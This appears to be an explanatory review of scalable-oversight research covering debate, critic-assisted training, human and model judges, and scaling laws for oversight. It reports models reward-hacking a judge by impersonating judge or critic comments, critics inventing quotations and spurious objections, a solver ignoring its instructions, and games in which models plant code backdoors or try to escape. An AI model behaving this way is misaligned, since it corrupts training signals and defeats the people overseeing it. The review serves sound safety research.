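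In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. This can greatly reduce how much the judge has to check. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one of them is wrong. One system, acting as critic, says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, the judge has only one step to examine.

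Debate assumes that the critic can find the mistake and that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) predicts that debates between better models will produce better verdicts as long as the models' skill at refuting grows along with their skill at arguing. Debate may fail if a model learns to write persuasive arguments whose flaws are too hard to find.

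Most experiments use a much shorter form of debate, in which one model gives an answer, another criticises it, and sometimes the first replies. They also differ in the kind of help they test. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage in the story experiments weakens when the judge can read the story too. Some of the benefit therefore came from giving the judge missing evidence, which is easier than helping a judge who has the evidence but can't assess it.

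### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic makes a model judge safer to train against. They trained a policy of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard competition-style maths questions. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they kept fixed. It could solve about 67 percent of the test questions itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

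In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. The share of votes in favour was the reward, so a solution with six votes earned 0.75. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which wrote a short critique of the solution before the judge voted. The critic earned 1 minus the solver's reward, or 0.25 in this example. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

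The baseline's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, while its reward kept rising. Debate peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level for many more training steps. The run with true answers reached 77.3 percent. Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between the baseline and training on the truth:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

For a developer without an answer key, keeping accuracy at its peak matters more than the extra two points, because they can't see accuracy start to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

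The baseline policy learned to manipulate the judge. It inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic, and it sometimes declared a problem flawed. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such impersonation. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic present, the policy still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it didn't learn to impersonate anyone, and the judge kept working through the solution in detail.

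Training also overrode the instructions given to the critic and the solver. Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely did, because attacking them earned more reward, and it began criticizing ambiguities in the wording of the problem. In a separate test, they told the solver to give wrong answers. It learned to ignore this instruction, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of a solver with normal instructions.

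#### Weaker judges and longer debates

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The policy hacked this judge faster, which fits Wang's finding that more skilled judges are harder to hack. The judge's reliability declined more slowly with a critique, and more slowly still when the solver could reply to the critique. With the reply, the policy trained against the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained against the normal judge with only a critique. The reply did not help with the normal judge in early tests.

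The judge's verdicts improved, but the models often learned to write poor reasoning in their debates. In front of the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. The solver answered in capital letters and accused the critic.

The critic could also hack the judge. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every question, whether or not the solution was right. The main runs limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will hack the judge unless developers restrict it. But a critic with 150 words may not have room to explain a subtle mistake.

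Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which debate raised the solver's accuracy but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms. The solver could already answer most of the questions correctly before training, so the researchers restricted how long it could reason. A critic that earns reward only when the judge rejects a solution gains nothing by being honest about a correct one, so if most solutions are correct, it has few real mistakes to find and a strong incentive to invent some.

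#### How far the results go

Slower training may explain part of debate's advantage. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only about half of each training batch trained the solver. A policy that changes more slowly takes longer to find a judge's weaknesses. A baseline with the same learning rate and the same amount of solver training would show how much the critic contributed. The comparison with the longer debate doesn't settle this, because an even smaller share of each batch there went to writing solutions.

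The evidence on whether the critic needs training is mixed. Kenton and colleagues found in early tests that a fixed critic did no better than the baseline. But they also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who selected the best of many outputs instead of training a model. Gould and colleagues found that critiques improved accuracy, but optimising the critic as well added little.

Another test suggests that the judge still limits what a critic can achieve. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train a critic in two ways. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they rewarded it for reaching the correct verdict itself, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of that verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to give a clear training signal, or it may have changed its verdict too rarely.

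All of these tests used maths questions with a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasion to be a bigger problem on tasks without one, which are the tasks that most need scalable oversight.

### When a critique helps

Elasky and colleagues studied single verdicts instead of training. A stronger model solved a problem, a copy of it said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic could agree or disagree freely, so it had no reason to attack good work. They first tested code and logic puzzles, and later added maths in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

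The table compares a judge who saw only the solution with one who also saw a single critique. The score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

| Task | Critic and judge | Solution alone | With one critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 |
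| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.773 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The critique clearly helped in the first four rows and made little difference in the rest. Elasky and colleagues count five successes out of eight because they mainly compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the solver argues for its own solution and nobody replies. By that comparison, debate also helped gpt-oss on maths. But the gpt-oss judge did at least as well there when it saw the solution with no argument, so debate mostly undid the harm done by one-sided advocacy.

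In the original code and logic tests, the pairs that benefited differed from the rest in having a critic that was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and a judge that checked the critic's claims itself. A review of transcripts found that the judges that benefited did their own checking in at least 91 percent of the correct verdicts they gave after a debate. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one, where it summarised the critique instead of testing it. Because there were only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

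Where debate helped, it mostly did so by reducing the judge's false-positive rate, which was 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower than under consultancy. The judge rejected correct solutions about as often under both. Reducing false positives before training is more useful than reducing false negatives, because a false positive rewards the policy for bad work. Rounds of argument after the first critique brought no further improvement.

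A reader of the later post objected that a judge's macro-F1 can depend on how often it answers "correct", apart from any skill. Suppose half of the solutions are correct and two judges guess at random. A judge who says "correct" half the time scores 0.50, while one who says it 90% of the time scores 0.40. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with a measure that scores random guessing at zero, and the five gains over consultancy remained. Accuracy also rose in those five cases, by 2.5 to 10.9 points.

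A critic's help may improve a judge's verdicts without making the judge better at judging. In the pairs that benefited, the judge's score was within about 3 points of the critic's. On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of the drop is because critics tend to be wrong about harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was often just approving the critic's conclusion.

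A developer who trusts the critic could use it as the judge. A weaker judge is worth keeping only if it can avoid being misled when the critic is mistaken or dishonest, and these experiments gave the critic no incentive to be dishonest.

### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Roughly half of the participants in each experiment started with a false general belief that could mislead them about the statements. For example, someone who believed that supersonic aircraft had never existed might wrongly think that American policy on them in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research.

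In one experiment, participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy argued for one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In another experiment, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements and answered questions. The adviser's statement was false about half the time. Accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

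Debate seems to have helped people correct mistakes, but they were still right only slightly more often than chance. The debate group also started with more wrong answers, so it had more room to improve. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussion after the debate brought no further improvement. Confidence partly predicted accuracy. In a pooled sample, 61.3 percent of all judgements were right, compared with 75 percent among the most confident 27.6 percent.

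A single adviser is a weaker alternative to debate in this experiment than in ordinary use, because the researchers told it which side to take. An assistant that chose its own answer would probably have been right much more often. Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model than the debaters, picked the true statement about 85 percent of the time before seeing any debate. Participants who copied its answers would have done far better than those who read the debates. Debate would still be useful if participants had reason to think the model might deceive them, but the experiment didn't test that.

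Recchia and colleagues compared people who had a model's help with the model answering alone. They asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions with help from a model that got three of them right when asked directly. People spent about seven minutes on each question and were right 71 percent of the time. They would have scored 75 percent by always accepting the model's direct answer.

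Half of these people first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much like a debate with one turn each. This made them more accurate when the model's direct answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others, but the study found no reliable overall benefit.

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and better evidence. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Freelancers scored 73 percent with the list and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4's answers were right 75 percent of the time.

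The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. *Confirmation bias* would produce this effect, because a person who expects an answer to be right may count every true detail as support for it. In the Lojban questions, for instance, a reader could confirm the translation of most words in a sentence and still miss the mistranslated one. Extra pay for correct answers didn't remove the effect.

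Ten other people worked without any AI and scored 73 percent on average. Two of them scored 89.6 and 87.5 percent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Some people can therefore judge these questions much better than the assisted groups did, though a group of ten is too small to show that the answers held people back.

These results don't rule out better forms of help. Experts thought only about 40 percent of GPT-4's suggested research questions would be useful to a non-expert, and a current model might write better ones. But it would probably also give more accurate answers, which people would find harder to improve on.

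### Models in place of people

Researchers often use weaker models as judges because experiments with people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues used both human and model judges in their debates. The table shows how often each kind of judge chose the true statement when the models had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
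| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. But a researcher who tested only GPT-5.2 would have concluded that debate helps judges, and one who tested only Gemma that it harms them. Neither result would have predicted how much people gained.

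The models already knew many of the answers, so Carro and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by instructing some of them to hold the false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the true statement 13.1 percent of the time before debate and 8.1 percent afterwards. The researchers also instructed the model to change its view if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. The human participants didn't have to be told what to believe, but a model that sticks to the false view may be unconvinced or may just be following the instruction to play a part.

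Combining verdicts by vote raised people's accuracy by almost 20 points but brought no reliable gain for panels of models. Panels of identical models became less accurate when they had to reach a consensus, partly because models in the minority switched to the majority's verdict even when it was wrong. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent for panels of seven judges drawn from five different models.

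Tests with model judges are directly relevant to a developer who plans to use a model as the judge. Kenton and colleagues make this argument for their own experiment, since a company may well use its previous model to train the next one. But their judge and policy had similar designs and training, and a person judging a far more capable system may make quite different mistakes, so only tests with people can show that a form of help works for them.

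### The gap between judge and system

A form of help that works for a slightly weaker judge may fail for a much weaker one. Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), using games between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it. They gave each model one score for overseeing and another for evading oversight. The Elo formula, which Arena also uses, turns the difference between two scores into a chance of winning. Under this formula, an overseer whose score equals its opponent's wins half the time, one 200 points behind wins 24 percent of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9 percent.

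Engels and colleagues then estimated how these scores change with an AI system's general ability. They modeled each score as flat until the system is capable enough to play the game at all, then rising in a straight line, then leveling off once more ability no longer helps. As both sides improve, oversight gets easier if the overseer's line is steeper than the opponent's, and harder if it is less steep.

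They also studied *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the overseer's and the opponent's skill at the game both rise by one point for each point of general ability, and the game gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. An overseer then has a 50 percent chance of beating an opponent with 400 more points of general ability. Splitting that gap into two steps of 200 points gives a 76 percent chance at each step and 58 percent overall. Four steps of 100 points give 52 percent overall. If the game gives the overseer no advantage, the chance is 9 percent with one step and 6 percent with two.

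For an opponent 400 points more capable than the first overseer, Engels and colleagues estimated the following chances of success with the best number of steps:

| Game | Overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after reading both | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful change to a program | 10.0% |
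| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 percent is by far the highest success rate, but a judge who chose a side at random would win 50 percent of the time, so debate gave the judge almost no advantage over guessing at this gap. In the other games, random play almost never wins. A gap of 400 points is also very large, since 24 points separated the first and seventh models on Arena in November 2026.

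The slopes in Debate were more encouraging. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions didn't get harder as the judges improved, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the opponents more than the overseers, but this was because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Working backdoors written by stronger models were no more likely to escape notice.

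The percentages are estimates about games, some of which differ greatly from real oversight. The models tried to deceive the overseer because they were instructed to, and in Wargames another model decided whether the escape had succeeded. The estimates for several steps come from multiplying the results for single steps, but a failure at one step could change the chance of failure at the next. Engels and colleagues also measured general ability by Arena scores, which record what visitors approve of.
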